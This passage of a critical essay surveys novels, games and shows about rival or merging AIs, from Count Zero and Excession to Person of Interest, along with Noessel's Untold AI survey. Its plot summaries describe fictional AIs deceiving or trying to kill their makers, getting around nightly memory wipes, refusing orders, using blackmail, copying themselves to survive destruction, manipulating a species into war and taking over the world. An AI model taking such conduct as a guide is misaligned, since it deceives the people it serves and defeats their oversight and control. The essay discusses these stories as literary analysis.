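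He concludes that it doesn't work. The novel uses the language of religion for the loa and the language of art for the boxes, but the language of power, with its weapons, gadgets, money and speed, still drives the story. Religion and art mostly slow it down. The boxes are supposed to stand outside the world of deals, but they stay there only because Baron Samedi kills Virek in time. The loa, meant to represent freedom through fragmentation, also have to hold a thriller's plot together.

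He finds the ending weak for the same reason. The plots come so close to converging that Angie could have joined the human world to the matrix, a bigger fusion than Wintermute's. Gibson has to step in to prevent this, scattering the characters into smaller lives. Virek is dead and the loa have won, but nothing endures except business. He concludes that *Count Zero* is about how hard it is to tell any story other than *Neuromancer*.

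### How far the verdict holds

Readers who remember one scene from *Count Zero* probably remember Virek's death, which is a duel between an AI and a human. Gibson wrote a world with many AIs but still ended the novel's plot by having one of them destroy a villain.

But Csicsery-Ronay judges whether dispersion gives the reader as much pleasure as fusion did, and whether it gives the human characters better lives. A novel can fail on both counts and still change what happens to its AIs. Gibson doesn't put the merged mind back together at the end of *Count Zero*, and in the third book he explains the split instead of reversing it.

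The complaint about Gibson stepping in also applies to the first novel. Its merger depends on a dead woman's secret compulsion and on a password that one of the AIs cannot know. That is at least as contrived as letting Marly go back to selling art, but it feels less so because the whole book leads up to it.

In a population of AIs, roughly all that endures is business. The loa will make more deals next year, with other people, and nobody will have won. Csicsery-Ronay counts this as a failure of meaning, and it is one for a reader who wants closure, but it is a fair description of how such a world would go on.

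His case is stronger where he draws on another critic, John Christie, who asks why the loa make deals at all and what people have that they could want. Part of the answer is that the loa live in the matrix and need someone to carry things, guard Angie and open doors. But Gibson never makes clear what they want done in the long run, and he shows their bargains with humans but hardly anything of what they trade, threaten or promise among themselves. A population of AIs might have competed better with the thriller plot if he had shown more of it, so *Count Zero* is weak evidence that a story about many AIs can't be exciting.

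*Neuromancer* won the Hugo, Nebula and Philip K. Dick awards, and its merger is the best known in the genre, but the merger lasted only one book. An outsider set off the break-up, and Gibson had a practical reason to want it, because a matrix with one all-powerful occupant leaves little for the next hacker to do. The break-up therefore doesn't show that merged minds tend to fall apart. The need to leave room for another plot also makes sequels a useful test of the dramatic explanation. Anyone who cites Wintermute and Neuromancer as a picture of where rival AIs end up is relying on only the first of three books.

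## Novels that kept many machine minds in play, 1964 to 2017

Gibson created the loa of *Count Zero* by breaking up a single mind. Other novelists began with many machines and never let one of them win. The six cases below can show whether an author can finish a story about many machines without choosing a winner, but not how common duels and mergers are, because these novels are exceptions.

### Swarms in *The Invincible*

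Stanisław Lem's *The Invincible* (1964) has more machines than most novels about AI, and they are much less intelligent. The crew of the *Invincible*, a heavily armed starship, lands on the barren planet Regis III to find out what happened to a sister ship, the *Condor*. The *Condor*'s crew is dead, and something wiped their memories before they died.

The scientists on board work out a probable history. Long ago an alien ship landed on the planet, and its robots outlived their makers. The robots could build more of themselves, so they evolved, and they fought each other. Lem calls this necroevolution, the evolution of matter that was never alive. The more powerful machines lost, and the survivors are metal "bushes" that stay in one place and swarms of tiny flying machines that look like insects.

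One of these tiny machines can do almost nothing alone, but when threatened they gather into a huge cloud and produce an electromagnetic surge that disables brains and computers. The cloud only reacts and can't plan an attack. The crew sends out its strongest weapon, an unmanned vehicle that fires antimatter, but the cloud scrambles its controls and the crew has to destroy the vehicle.

No single machine on Regis III can win, because none of them can give orders to the rest. It is less clear whether they form a population of AIs, since the machines in a swarm are nearly identical and have nothing to bargain over. The wars that shaped them ended long ago, and in broad outline the planet's history looks like a duel that one design won.

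Lem can end the novel because the humans stop fighting and go home. The crew realises that it could destroy the swarms only by wrecking the whole planet. Four men are still missing, so Rohan, the navigator, goes into the canyons alone to look for them, although neither he nor his commander expects him to succeed. He stays calm and wears a device that hides his brain activity, and the machines leave him alone. He finds some of the men dead, returns to the ship, and wants people to leave the planet as it is. The critic Jerzy Jarzębski argues in an afterword that humans' advantage over the swarms is their ability to stop fighting.

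### The factions of the TechnoCore

In Dan Simmons's four *Hyperion* novels (1989–1997), people live on more than 200 planets, and portals called farcasters link most of them. The TechnoCore, a civilisation of AIs that broke away from human control, built and runs the portals, and nobody knows where the Core is.

In the first book, an AI called Johnny, who has a human body and the personality of the poet John Keats, tells a detective that the Core has three factions. The Stables want to keep living alongside humans, and the Volatiles want to get rid of them. The Ultimates care only about building a godlike mind, the Ultimate Intelligence, even if that mind replaces them.

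Each faction behaves like a character with one aim, so the reader can follow the politics without keeping track of a whole civilisation of AIs. But this also means the number of AIs hardly matters, because three individual AIs with the same aims would give nearly the same story.

Simmons tells most of it from the human side. In *The Fall of Hyperion* (1990), Meina Gladstone, who leads the human government, learns that the Core lives inside the farcaster network and is behind an invasion of human worlds. She orders her forces to destroy the network, which also wrecks her own civilisation. This ends the invasion at the close of the book, but the Core survives. *Endymion* (1996) opens 274 years later, with the Core secretly helping the Catholic Church bring the dead back to life. In the last two books it acts mainly through a few agents, such as the killer Rhadamanth Nemes, and looks much more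 like a single enemy.

*The Rise of Endymion* (1997) traces the Core's ancestry to Tierra, a real simulation from the early 1990s in which short programs copied themselves, mutated and evolved parasites. Simmons credited *Out of Control*, Kevin Kelly's book about machines that behave like living things. This origin makes the Core's factions more believable, because programs that evolved by exploiting one another have no particular reason to share a goal.

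Even so, Simmons doesn't expect the factions to last. The Ultimates want one mind at the top, and a Core AI called Ummon reveals that a machine Ultimate Intelligence is at war with a human one in the far future. The many AIs lead to a larger duel than any between Colossus and its enemies.

### Gossip among the Minds

Iain M. Banks's *Excession* (1996) shows far more of how AIs deal with one another. It belongs to a series about the Culture, a rich interstellar society that AIs called Minds run for the benefit of its people. Most of the Minds in the novel are ships, with names such as *Sleeper Service* and *Serious Callers Only*. They send each other messages, take sides and gossip.

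A black sphere that seems older than the universe appears at the edge of Culture space, and nobody can find out what is inside. An informal group of Minds, the Interesting Times Gang, takes charge of the response. Some members also secretly plan to stop the Affront, a species that is systematically cruel to its subject peoples and its own females. They manipulate the Affront into stealing a store of old Culture warships, to give the Culture an excuse for war.

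The Minds have ordinary social reasons to stay separate. They already have more resources than they need, so none would gain much by absorbing another. A Mind that dislikes the way the others live can leave and become an Eccentric, as *Sleeper Service* has, at least nominally. The usual penalty for bad behaviour is a bad reputation. When the ship *Grey Area* reads people's thoughts without permission, other ships shun it and use an obscene nickname for it. This social pressure is close to the self-enforcing moral code that Bostrom describes, but it doesn't prevent the conspiracy, because the conspirators think they are doing the right thing.

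A society this comfortable doesn't produce much plot. Educating Silicon, a blog that includes *Excession* in its list of AI stories, says the list has more dystopias than utopias because utopia is boring to write about. Banks brings in trouble from outside. He calls the sphere an Outside Context Problem, a threat so unfamiliar that a civilisation has never thought to prepare for it. Part of the idea came from the computer game *Civilization*, in which a player who still has wooden sailing ships can suddenly meet a battleship.

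Near the end, *Sleeper Service* sends out 80,000 warships, and the sphere releases a wave of destructive energy towards it. In desperation the ship transmits a complete copy of its mind into the sphere. The wave stops, the sphere vanishes, and the short war with the Affront ends too. The original Mind flies away and carries on, so the scene ends in neither a duel nor a merger, though it resembles the start of each in turn. Banks also closes the human story of Dajeil, who has kept herself pregnant for 40 years after a violent break-up and now decides to have the child.

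Readers disagreed about whether the Minds in *Excession* could carry a novel. Kirkus Reviews called the book brilliantly inventive but "a mess", and complained that chattering spaceships didn't make up for the lack of real characters. Peter Tieryas, in a later piece for Tor.com, thought listening to the Minds talk was part of the joy. *Excession* is a better test than *Count Zero* of whether a story about many AIs can be exciting, and at least some readers found it so.

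### Software wildlife

In *Maelstrom* (2001), Peter Watts, a Canadian novelist with a PhD in marine biology, put an ecosystem inside the internet. The novel is set in the middle of this century, after decades in which programmers wrote viruses, filters to stop them, and new viruses that changed shape to get past the filters. Tired of reprogramming everything by hand, they eventually gave the programs genes and a source of random variation and left the rest to natural selection, which works very fast when a generation lasts a split second. The network is now so violent that people call it Maelstrom, but they can't do without it.

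One chapter of the novel, excerpted in Entertrained's *Maelstrom*, follows a single program. Other programs have attacked it and lived off it, and it has rewritten itself so often that it has almost nothing in common with the virus it came from. It once had a purpose but now only breeds. People defend their data with "smart gels", computers made from cultured brain cells. In BingeBooks' *maelstrom 2*, another extract from the novel, a technician admits that this defence has gone wrong.

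None of these programs could take over the network, because any successful one soon meets parasites and mutated copies of itself. The competition would continue, but it wouldn't give Watts a plot, so he takes one from the human world. According to Publishers Weekly's summary, Lenie Clarke comes ashore after an earthquake and unwittingly becomes a symbol for the refugees. Achilles Desjardins, who works for an emergency agency, finds that her route matches the spread of Behemoth, a microbe that could take over the planet. Maelstrom is somehow involved in both.

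That hand turns out to be a merger. A catalogue entry on *Maelstrom* describes a colonial superorganism that assembles itself from the software wildlife and starts to manipulate the real world in Clarke's name. Watts may have had a biologist's reason for this, since living cells have also joined into colonies. He named the part of the book that contains the breeding program "Volvox", after an alga that lives that way. He also had a practical reason, since one big program can take an interest in Clarke and talk to her in a way that millions of tiny ones can't. The merger doesn't leave a single winner, though, because in the sequel, *βehemoth* (2004), several digital monsters are using Clarke's name five years later.

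The setting is more plausible than it sounds. Johnston's *Webbots and Machinic Agency*, an essay on Daniel Suarez's novel *Daemon*, argues that people increasingly see the real internet as an ecosystem, with software arms races and perhaps simple forms of artificial life. Watts is a little disappointed that his prediction hasn't come true. His blog post *Some People Just Want to Watch the Internet Burn* gives a likely reason. Criminals want programs that reliably steal credit card numbers, and a program that evolves may stop doing so.

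The post also covers an experiment by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google, in which self-copying programs appeared without anyone designing them. The researchers filled a computer's memory with random 64-byte strings and treated each as a program in a very simple language. They repeatedly joined two strings, ran the result, which could rewrite itself as it ran, and cut it in half again. Usually nothing interesting happened, but after thousands or millions of these encounters, some strings began to copy themselves and quickly took over. Different kinds of copier then competed for space and running time. No copiers appeared in one of the languages the team tried, and nobody has a general theory of why they appear in the others.

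This gives some support to Watts's picture, because the competition didn't stop when the copiers took over. But strings of 64 bytes have no plans and can't make agreements, so the experiment is weak evidence of what AIs with goals would do to each other.

### Viruses that trade

William Hertling's *A.I. Apocalypse* (2012) begins much like *Maelstrom*'s backstory, but its viruses become intelligent. Leon Tsarev is a high-school student whose uncle works for the Russian mob. The uncle forces him to write a virus for the mob's botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Leon copies ideas from biology so the virus can evolve, and it infects nearly every computer in the world. Phones, cars and payment systems stop working, and food and emergency services soon run short.

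The viruses go on evolving, learn to communicate and trade with one another, and build a civilisation in which some are friendly to humans and others aren't. Trade gives them a reason to stay separate that Watts's programs don't have, because a virus that destroys a trading partner loses a supplier.

Hertling's plot depends on a deadline. Leon and his friends have to befriend the viruses or get rid of them before people starve or the military steps in, so the reader can wait for one clear answer while the viruses' own affairs grow more complicated.

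The next book in the series, *The Last Firewall* (2013), is set in 2035, when AIs and robots are part of everyday life and a system of social reputation keeps them from doing harm. An AI called Adam gets around the system and tries to take over the world, and a nineteen-year-old woman has to stop him. Hertling kept a world full of AIs but returned to a plot about fighting one villain, much as Gibson did with Virek in *Count Zero*.

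### A population that is running out

C. Robert Cargill's *Sea of Rust* (2017) is a borderline case. Robots have killed all the humans, and giant minds called One World Intelligences have been fighting each other ever since. The two main survivors, CISSUS and VIRGIL, grow by absorbing individual robots, uploading their memories and using their bodies as soldiers. Robots that refuse to join hide in the wasteland.

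The narrator, Brittle, used to look after a dying man and his wife. Now she takes parts from robots that are breaking down, because nobody makes new ones. Her most dangerous enemy among the free robots is Mercer. The two are separate minds, but they are the same model and need the same parts, which gives them a very good reason to fight.

The free robots are therefore losing members both to the giants and to each other, with no practical way to replace them. Rucker's boppers also resist absorption, but they build new boppers, so their city can recover from a war. A population can survive a lot of killing and merging if newcomers keep arriving, but without them even slow losses will eventually leave only a few giants fighting each other.

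Brittle joins a group escorting Rebekah, a robot who carries part of a defeated giant, TACITUS. If its followers can reunite the scattered parts, TACITUS may be able to fight the other two giants. So even the resistance to the merged minds depends on reassembling another large mind. The journey ends without any giant having won, and Cargill's next novel in the same world, *Day Zero* (2021), goes back to the beginning of the uprising.

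### How the techniques compare

Each author gives the reader a smaller question to care about and answers that one.

| Novel | The smaller question | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| *The Invincible* | What happened to the *Condor*, and will Rohan get back? | The swarms still hold the planet |
| *The Fall of Hyperion* | Can people stop the invasion? | The Core survives |
| *Excession* | Will the sphere or the Affront start a disaster? | The Minds still disagree about when to use force |
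| *Maelstrom* | How are Clarke and the microbe connected? | Software keeps evolving |
| *A.I. Apocalypse* | Can people get their computers back? | AIs become part of everyday life |
| *Sea of Rust* | Can Rebekah finish her journey? | No giant has won |

This counts against a strong version of the dramatic explanation, in which a story about many AIs can't have a satisfying end. The ending has to answer some question, but it doesn't have to be which AI wins. A weaker version still holds, because all six authors had to add a second story, usually about a person, while a writer with two rival AIs can get an ending from the rivalry.

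The second story also takes up space. Rohan walks through a canyon full of machines without learning how they came to live together, and Gladstone defeats the Core's invasion without hearing the factions argue. A narrow viewpoint makes a huge competition readable by leaving most of it out. Brittle's viewpoint leaves out less than most because she is one of the competitors and has to scavenge, bargain and fight to stay alive.

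Turning AIs into characters, as Banks does, lets readers see how they deal with one another, but it risks making them people with unusual bodies. Walton, in *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction*, complains that AI fiction keeps returning to old questions about whether machines can feel, love or revolt, while many harms from real AI, such as its effects on inequality, have no close human equivalent. One exception Walton discusses is A. E. Currie's *Death Ray* (2022), where three AIs are modelled on the same dead man. Having three versions of him makes it harder to treat any one of them as simply him. Simmons's factions have the opposite effect, since they reduce a whole civilisation to a few personalities.

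Lem and Watts avoid this by treating the machines as a landscape with its own ecology. This is probably the best way to show competition that nobody directs, but machines portrayed this way can't make offers or keep promises. Lem accepts that limit and lets his humans leave, while Watts merges part of his landscape into something that can speak.

All six novels or their sequels contain a duel or merger, though *Excession* has only a narrow escape from one. Lem's and Cargill's novels fit the idea that writers have noticed something true about rival powers. Both writers thought about how competition removes competitors, and their stories end with fewer kinds of machine than they began with. Adam and the superorganism in *Maelstrom* look more like solutions to a writing problem, because each gives the human characters a single opponent or partner.

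## Duels and mergers in games, film and television, 2000 to 2024

*Deus Ex* (2000), a role-playing shooter from the studio Ion Storm, sets two AIs against each other and then merges them. Unlike most novels, it has several endings, because the player decides what to do about the merged AI.

Deus Ex is set in 2052, like Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict". A plague is spreading, and two secret societies, the Illuminati and a breakaway group called Majestic 12, are fighting over who will run the world. The player controls JC Denton, an anti-terrorism agent. A hacker called Daedalus helps Denton escape from a Majestic 12 prison and later turns out to be an AI. When Morgan Everett of the Illuminati uses Daedalus to attack Majestic 12, its leader, Bob Page, responds with a newer AI, Icarus. The two AIs seem headed for a duel, but they merge into a new one, Helios, which seizes control of the world's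 communications.

Denton then has three options. He can destroy the base that houses Helios, which would bring down the global network and leave a world of small city states. He can put the Illuminati back in charge. Or he can merge with Helios and rule as a benevolent dictator. The designers kept this choice separate from the player's earlier decisions so nobody would get stuck with an ending because of something they had done hours before without understanding it.

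All three options come after the AIs have merged, though. The player can choose who governs the world but can't keep Daedalus and Icarus apart, arrange a treaty between them or bring in a third AI. The designers may have taken the merger from *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, which they listed among their influences. That makes *Deus Ex* weak independent evidence of how rival AIs would behave.

*Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015) has a merger and then a duel. The inventor Tony Stark helps create Ultron, an AI meant to keep the peace, and Ultron almost immediately attacks JARVIS, the AI that assists Stark. JARVIS survives by scattering himself across the internet, where he keeps Ultron away from nuclear launch codes. Stark puts JARVIS into an artificial body that Ultron had ordered for himself, and the being that wakes up, Vision, says he is neither Ultron nor JARVIS. Vision then shuts Ultron out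 of the internet and destroys his last robot body. The merger leaves Ultron out, so the film still needs a fight to get rid of him.

### The Machine and Samaritan

*Person of Interest*, which Noessel's *Untold AI* survey ranked first, had much more screen time for its two AIs. It began in 2011 as a crime show. Harold Finch, a billionaire, has built the Machine, an AI that predicts terrorist attacks, for the US government. It also predicts ordinary murders, which the government ignores, so Finch hires John Reese, a former CIA agent, to prevent them. In the third season, Finch learns that a former colleague, Arthur Claypool, was working on a similar system called Samaritan.

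The biggest difference in design is how much each system reveals. The Machine gives Finch only a social security number, and he has to find out whether the person is a future victim or a future killer. Samaritan gives its operators everything it has collected and concluded. Abigail Nussbaum points out in PopMatters' *This Is the Next World* that the two also organise information differently. The show presents the Machine's view as a messy collage of images and recordings, and Samaritan's as clean lines on a white background.

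Finch limited the Machine because he was afraid of it. More than forty earlier versions had tried to deceive or kill him within hours. He taught the version he kept to care about people and also made it delete its memories every night. The Machine got around this by setting up a company whose employees typed its memories back in from printouts. Samaritan has no comparable training. John Greer, a disillusioned Cold War spy, offers it to the government as an obedient system, but once it is running, Greer serves it. According to the fan wiki TV Tropes, Samaritan won't take orders that don't fit its own plans.

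Both AIs need people to act for them. The Machine's main agent is Root, a hacker and former contract killer who worships it, while Reese, the detective Lionel Fusco and Sameen Shaw, a former government assassin, help for their own reasons. In "God Mode", an AI tells an agent in real time where to move and whom to shoot. Samaritan also has believers, such as Claire Mahoney, a student who lost her parents in a senseless accident and wants someone to put the world in order. It uses blackmail to keep others, such as Jeff Blackwell, an ex-convict who fears going back to prison. Nussbaum thinks the two sides mostly disagree about what kind of god they want.

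### From the stock exchange to the satellite

In "If-Then-Else" (January 2015), Samaritan crashes the New York stock market. Finch's team breaks into the exchange to repair the damage, and Samaritan's agents trap them in a break room. The Machine simulates possible plans, which the viewer sees as ordinary scenes. In the first, Finch dies. In the second, Reese kills himself and everyone else in the room with a grenade. With time running out, the Machine chooses a plan that gives the team a 2.07% chance of surviving. The chance rises to 22.48% when Shaw arrives with explosives. She stays behind so the others can escape, and Samaritan's agents shoot and capture her.

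Flashbacks show Finch teaching the Machine chess and then warning it that people aren't pieces to sacrifice. The rule puts the Machine at a disadvantage because Samaritan doesn't have one like it. The contest also looks less like chess than the flashbacks suggest, because instead of predicting a single opponent, the Machine spends most of its simulations working out what armed agents, its own team and a man in a bomb vest will do.

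Samaritan wins the next major round, in "YHWH" (May 2015). The Machine has given away its location in the national power grid, and Samaritan uses blackouts and power surges to destroy it piece by piece until only the part in New York is left. Finch and Root compress its core onto memory chips in a briefcase and carry it away. In TVLine's *Person Of Interest EPs Talk Finale's 'Insidious' Corrections* (2015), Jonathan Nolan, the series' creator, compared what was left to a strand of DNA and said the question for the next season was whether it would grow back into the same Machine.

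Gizmodo's *Person Of Interest's Machine Shows Its True Superpower*, a recap of the episode, suggested that the Machine might eventually win by evolving, since it had spent the season adapting to defeats while Samaritan faced no serious challenge. Finch tries something similar in the fifth season, putting miniature versions of both AIs on a laptop inside a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, and making them fight repeatedly. The Machine always loses. An IGN interviewer put the number of defeats in the trillions, while SpoilerTV's *Person of Interest* (2016), a review of the next-to-last episode, put it in the billions.

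In that episode, ".exe" (June 2016), Finch enters the National Security Agency's headquarters with a virus, ICE-9, that will kill both AIs. Greer tries to talk him out of it, saying that a superintelligence will raise humanity to a higher level and that he would prefer Samaritan and the Machine to do it together. It isn't clear whether he means a merger or a partnership, and Finch isn't interested in either. Greer then has Samaritan pump the air out of the room, killing himself in an attempt to kill Finch, the only person able to activate the virus. The Machine helps Finch escape. It could have imitated his voice and given the password itself, but it leaves the decision to him, and he activates the virus.

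Samaritan has kept a backup in a Federal Reserve vault. In the finale, "return 0", Finch and Reese get the virus into the vault's computers, but Samaritan sends a compressed copy of itself to an old Russian satellite. Someone has to upload a copy of the Machine to the same satellite from a rooftop that a missile is about to hit. Finch plans to go, but Reese has secretly arranged with the Machine to take his place. The upload works, Reese dies, and the Machine's copy destroys Samaritan's.

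### Why the Machine wins the last fight

The Machine's victory needs explaining because it had never won before. Fowler and Goldman (2016) asked Nolan and Greg Plageman, who ran the show together, about this. Nolan credited the practice. He compared the two AIs, without their armies, to champions chosen to fight for two sides, and thought the Machine was simply better in that kind of fight. Plageman added that the virus had weakened Samaritan enough to make the fight more equal. TV Tropes credits Root, who had changed the Machine's code so that it could defend itself.

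Nolan's explanation doesn't fit the simulations very well. The laptop fights also used stripped-down copies of both AIs, with no armies, so they resembled the satellite fight more than the war on the ground. If there were only a billion laptop fights, and each was independent, the Machine's chance of winning under those conditions was almost certainly below about three in a billion. Something important must have changed. Root's new code is the best candidate, because it altered the Machine itself, but the show spends little time on it. Viewers also can't watch the satellite fight closely enough to judge, and Nolan admitted it was hard to visualise.

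Strictly speaking, the original Machine doesn't survive either. ICE-9 destroys it, and the copy comes back to Earth without knowing what happened. The original has left it a recording that includes the line "Let me tell you who you are," as quoted in Person of Interest Wiki's *Return 0*. The copy has the same purpose and goes back to the same work, so it is reasonable to count it as the same AI. But Nolan's question about whether the Machine would still be itself applies even more strongly to the copy than to the briefcase.

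### Was it ever AI against AI?

Shortly before the last three episodes of *Person of Interest* aired, the fan site Nerdophiles (2016) published an essay arguing that the real conflict was between people and Samaritan, with the Machine on the people's side, rather than between the two AIs. The essay starts from the conflicts taught in high-school English (man against man, nature, society, himself or technology), all of which include a person. It also argues that Samaritan's weakness is its belief that it can predict and control everyone.

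The essay predicted that people, not another AI, would defeat Samaritan, which was half right. Finch's virus does most of the damage and Reese gets the Machine's copy to the satellite, but the copy destroys what is left of Samaritan. The essay also predicted that Blackwell would turn against Samaritan, but he never does. He stabs Fusco, and Shaw later kills him. The essay specifically ruled out a final battle between two AIs on a digital battlefield, which is almost exactly how the series ends.

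The argument from the English syllabus is also weak, because a character doesn't have to be human. Nolan described the whole series as the Machine's development from a notion into a person. The times when the AIs deal with each other directly, or nearly so, are a better test of the objection.

| Episode | How the AIs meet | Result | What people contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Prophets" | Each guides an agent in a gunfight | Both agents survive | They do the shooting |
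| "The Cold War" | They talk through Root and a young boy | No agreement | They lend their voices |
| "YHWH" | Samaritan attacks the Machine through the power grid | Samaritan wins | They carry the Machine's core away |
| Fifth-season simulations | Copies fight on a laptop | Samaritan wins every time | Finch sets up the fights |
| "return 0" | Copies fight on a satellite | The Machine wins | Finch releases the virus and Reese uploads the copy |

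"The Cold War", the episode before "If-Then-Else", is the closest the two AIs come to negotiating. Samaritan considers itself a god and, by TV Tropes' account, nearly admits that it leaves humans alive only because it needs them. The Machine wants people to make their own choices. Neither makes an offer that the other could accept, and Samaritan then attacks the stock exchange.

These scenes show a real conflict between the AIs. Samaritan hunts the Machine across the power grid, and not merely to get at Finch. But such scenes take up very little of the series, and people almost entirely determine how the most important ones turn out. Nerdophiles was right that the show is mainly about what people decide.

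The second AI in Person of Interest is more than a powerful ally that the story could do without. In the episode ".exe", the Machine shows Finch a simulation of a world in which he never built it. Samaritan exists there anyway, Root works for Greer, and nobody can stop them. If the simulation is accurate, people need a second AI to have a chance against the first. The show couldn't have made this claim about how a world with several AIs differs from a world with one if Samaritan had been its only AI.

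### What 103 episodes allowed

*Colossus: The Forbin Project* runs about 100 minutes, during which its two computers meet, merge and take over the world. In the television series *Person of Interest*, Samaritan comes fully online at the end of the third season, which leaves 35 episodes, or roughly 25 hours, for it and the Machine to coexist.

The extra time lets the show portray a long period in which neither AI has won. In the fourth season, the Machine's team hides under false identities while Samaritan puts surveillance software on schoolchildren's computers and buys newspapers to get rid of inconvenient journalists. It also reorganises the government of a small town to hide a factory that makes brain implants. Most people carry on with their lives. io9's *Forget Skynet* praised the show for depicting an AI takeover that hardly anyone notices. This would be difficult in a two-hour film,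 which would have little time left for anything else.

A long series can also let one side lose badly without ending the story. In *Person of Interest*, the Machine goes from occupying the whole power grid to fitting in a briefcase, and the writers then have another season to rebuild it. The series also has time for a smaller rivalry between two gang leaders, Elias and Dominic, who fight for control of New York throughout the fourth season. In "YHWH", Samaritan decides that both are troublemakers, and its sniper kills Dominic and badly wounds Elias. According to The A.V. Club's review, the two men were so absorbed in each other that they overlooked the god above them. Readers who think of AI conflict as a contest between two rivals could likewise overlook a more powerful third party.

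But the show never adds a third major AI, even though nothing in its world prevents one and the government's interest in Samaritan shows that buyers exist. This was partly because CBS wanted a new crime to solve most weeks, and a third AI would have needed its own agents, history and way of seeing the world. The SpoilerTV review complains that the weekly cases took time from a war that then ended too quickly.

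### Why only one survives

The same writers ended two seasons differently. They wrote "YHWH" while planning for another season, and both AIs survived, although the Machine only barely did. They wrote "return 0" expecting it to be the last episode, and Samaritan died. The dramatic explanation predicts this difference, and the comparison is better evidence than one between different stories because the AIs and the world stayed the same.

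Plageman's comments support this reading. CBS had cut the fifth season to 13 episodes, which he and Nolan took as a sign that the show was finished. In an interview that TV Series Finale quotes, Plageman says they didn't want to tread water in case the show came back, and decided, "Let's give it a satisfying ending." He said elsewhere that the finale was what they had always envisioned. CBS may therefore have decided when the war ended without changing who won.

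Killing Samaritan answered the main question, while keeping the Machine left room for a revival and let the last scene repeat the beginning of the series. In PopMatters, Nussbaum calls this ending "more than a little pat". In her view, it tries to put the genie back in the bottle, even though a central theme of the show for years had been that nobody could.

The rest of the show has aged well as a forecast. Semafor's *Jonathan Nolan’s ‘Person of Interest’ predicted AI. Westworld is helping build it* (2025) lists a gunfight over game consoles whose graphics chips the team needs, and a large-scale theft of generators by Samaritan, which needs the energy. Nolan credits such details to his fellow writers and to people he had talked to who worked on AI, including two founders of DeepMind. This is some reason to trust the writers' judgement about what AI systems would need, but much less reason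 to trust the duel as a forecast, because the producers explained that ending in terms of sacrifice, satisfaction and what the audience deserved.

### Two later variations

Nolan returned to rival machines in the third season of *Westworld* (2020), which he made with Lisa Joy. An AI called Rehoboam predicts and steers the lives of nearly everyone on Earth. Its predecessor, Solomon, in a disused facility in Mexico, supplies the plan that defeats Rehoboam. This resembles the fight between the old and new computers in *Vulcan's Hammer*, except that a human makes the final decision. Caleb, a construction worker and former soldier, gains control of Rehoboam and tells it to erase itself.

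The season's more original conflict is between copies of one AI. Dolores, an android, copies her mind into several other bodies so that she can trust her allies completely. One copy lives as an executive, Charlotte Hale, and becomes attached to Hale's family. After a bomb kills them, the copy turns against Dolores, and in the fourth season she rules humanity. Most stories in this tradition reduce two AIs to one, but here one AI becomes several, who stop agreeing because they have lived different lives.

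*Terminator Zero* (2024), an animated series, gives Skynet a rival. In Tokyo in 1997, the scientist Malcolm Lee builds an AI called Kokoro to protect people from Skynet, but he isn't sure it will take their side. Kokoro spends much of the season questioning him about whether humanity deserves saving. Both AIs are still running at the end. Screen stories rarely leave such rivals in place, and the writers were most likely saving the duel for later, but Netflix cancelled the series after eight episodes.

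## Why writers choose duels and mergers: a 2018 survey and the dramatic explanation

A few chosen stories can't show how often writers end with one AI, and the nearest thing to a count is *Untold AI*, Chris Noessel's survey of film and television. It began at a 2017 workshop in Norway, where Noessel and eight participants wrote every screen AI they could think of on sticky notes and grouped them by theme. Noessel later added titles from Wikipedia and IMDb, bringing the total to about 120 films, series and episodes, from *Metropolis* (1927) to releases of 2017.

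For each title, he asked what it implied people should do about AI now, and he called the answers takeaways. A title could have several, and he added a new one to his list when none fitted, which gave him 35 in total. He judged whole stories rather than individual AIs, because a film with a good AI and a bad one has a different lesson from a film with only one of them.

He then read manifestos about AI from research groups and reduced their recommendations to a list of imperatives, such as keeping AI controllable. He compared the two lists to find which recommendations had no story to illustrate them. His published result listed 22 imperatives that appeared on screen and 27 that were missing.

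The most common takeaway in *Untold AI* is that AI will be a useful servant, followed by evil people using AI for evil and AI trying to subjugate humanity. "Multiple AIs balance", meaning that the AIs keep each other in check so that none is an overwhelming threat, comes 24th. But titles with that takeaway average 85% on the Tomatometer, the share of critics who reviewed them favourably. That is the fifth-highest average among the 34 takeaways with a rating.

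These ratings are weak evidence that writers are neglecting an idea that critics like, because Noessel names only three stories of this kind: *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, *Person of Interest* and *Avengers: Age of Ultron*. *Age of Ultron* has a rating of 75%, so the other two must average about 90%. One more film with a rating of 40% would lower the average to about 74% and drop the takeaway from fifth place to around tenth. The critics may also have liked *Colossus* and *Person of Interest* for reasons unrelated to the number of AIs in them.

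### Three stories about balance that don't end in balance

*Colossus* is an odd choice for this takeaway, because its two AIs join forces against everyone else. Noessel knew this. In *Untold AI video*, Noessel staged a mock awards ceremony for the titles that best matched the science, and *Colossus* came third. The presenter, a talking spaceship, explains that the film's AI "finds and merges with another defense AI", then praises the film for showing that several AIs can balance each other, "at least for a while".

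Even that is generous, because Colossus and Guardian never restrain each other.

The other two titles are better examples of balance. JARVIS keeps Ultron away from the nuclear launch codes, and the Machine gives people some protection from Samaritan for two seasons. But Vision destroys Ultron, and a copy of the Machine destroys Samaritan. All three of the survey's examples of balance therefore end in a duel or a merger, and someone counting endings would classify them as the opposite of balance. Noessel's classification isn't exactly a mistake, because he was tagging lessons, and a story can teach a lesson halfway through.

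A second puzzle is that balance appears both as something screen stories teach and as something they leave out. Noessel's 27 missing imperatives include building superintelligences that balance each other, to avoid an intelligence monopoly. He may have matched the takeaway about balance to a different imperative, preventing any one group from monopolising intelligence, which he counted as present.

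The two entries also differ slightly. AIs can balance each other by accident, whereas the manifestos called for people to arrange it. Nobody in *Colossus* or *Person of Interest* sets out to build a balanced pair. Tony Stark comes closer, since he finishes Vision to stop Ultron, but he is acting in an emergency and hopes for a quick victory. *Terminator Zero*, in which a scientist builds Kokoro to oppose Skynet, would be a better match, but it came out six years after the survey.

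Noessel also offered plot ideas to writers who wanted to fill the gaps. In one, anarchists smash some government servers and release the superintelligences inside, which fight each other while people hide underground. In another, there are five colony ships whose AIs have developed differently. Four of the ships fail, and the last reaches its destination and meets an alien AI. Noessel had just noticed that balance was missing from these stories, but the suggestions still contain a war and a sole survivor. Perhaps the habit is strong enough to affect even people who are trying to avoid it.

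### What one person's survey can show

Noessel calls the tagging "much more of a craft than a science" and describes his site as a hobbyist blog. He did all the tagging himself, so we can't tell how far a second person would have agreed. He also covered only film and television, which leaves out Banks, Lem, Rucker and every other novelist who wrote about many machines together. His column listing the AIs in each title omitted Samaritan, although he had taken it into account in the takeaways.

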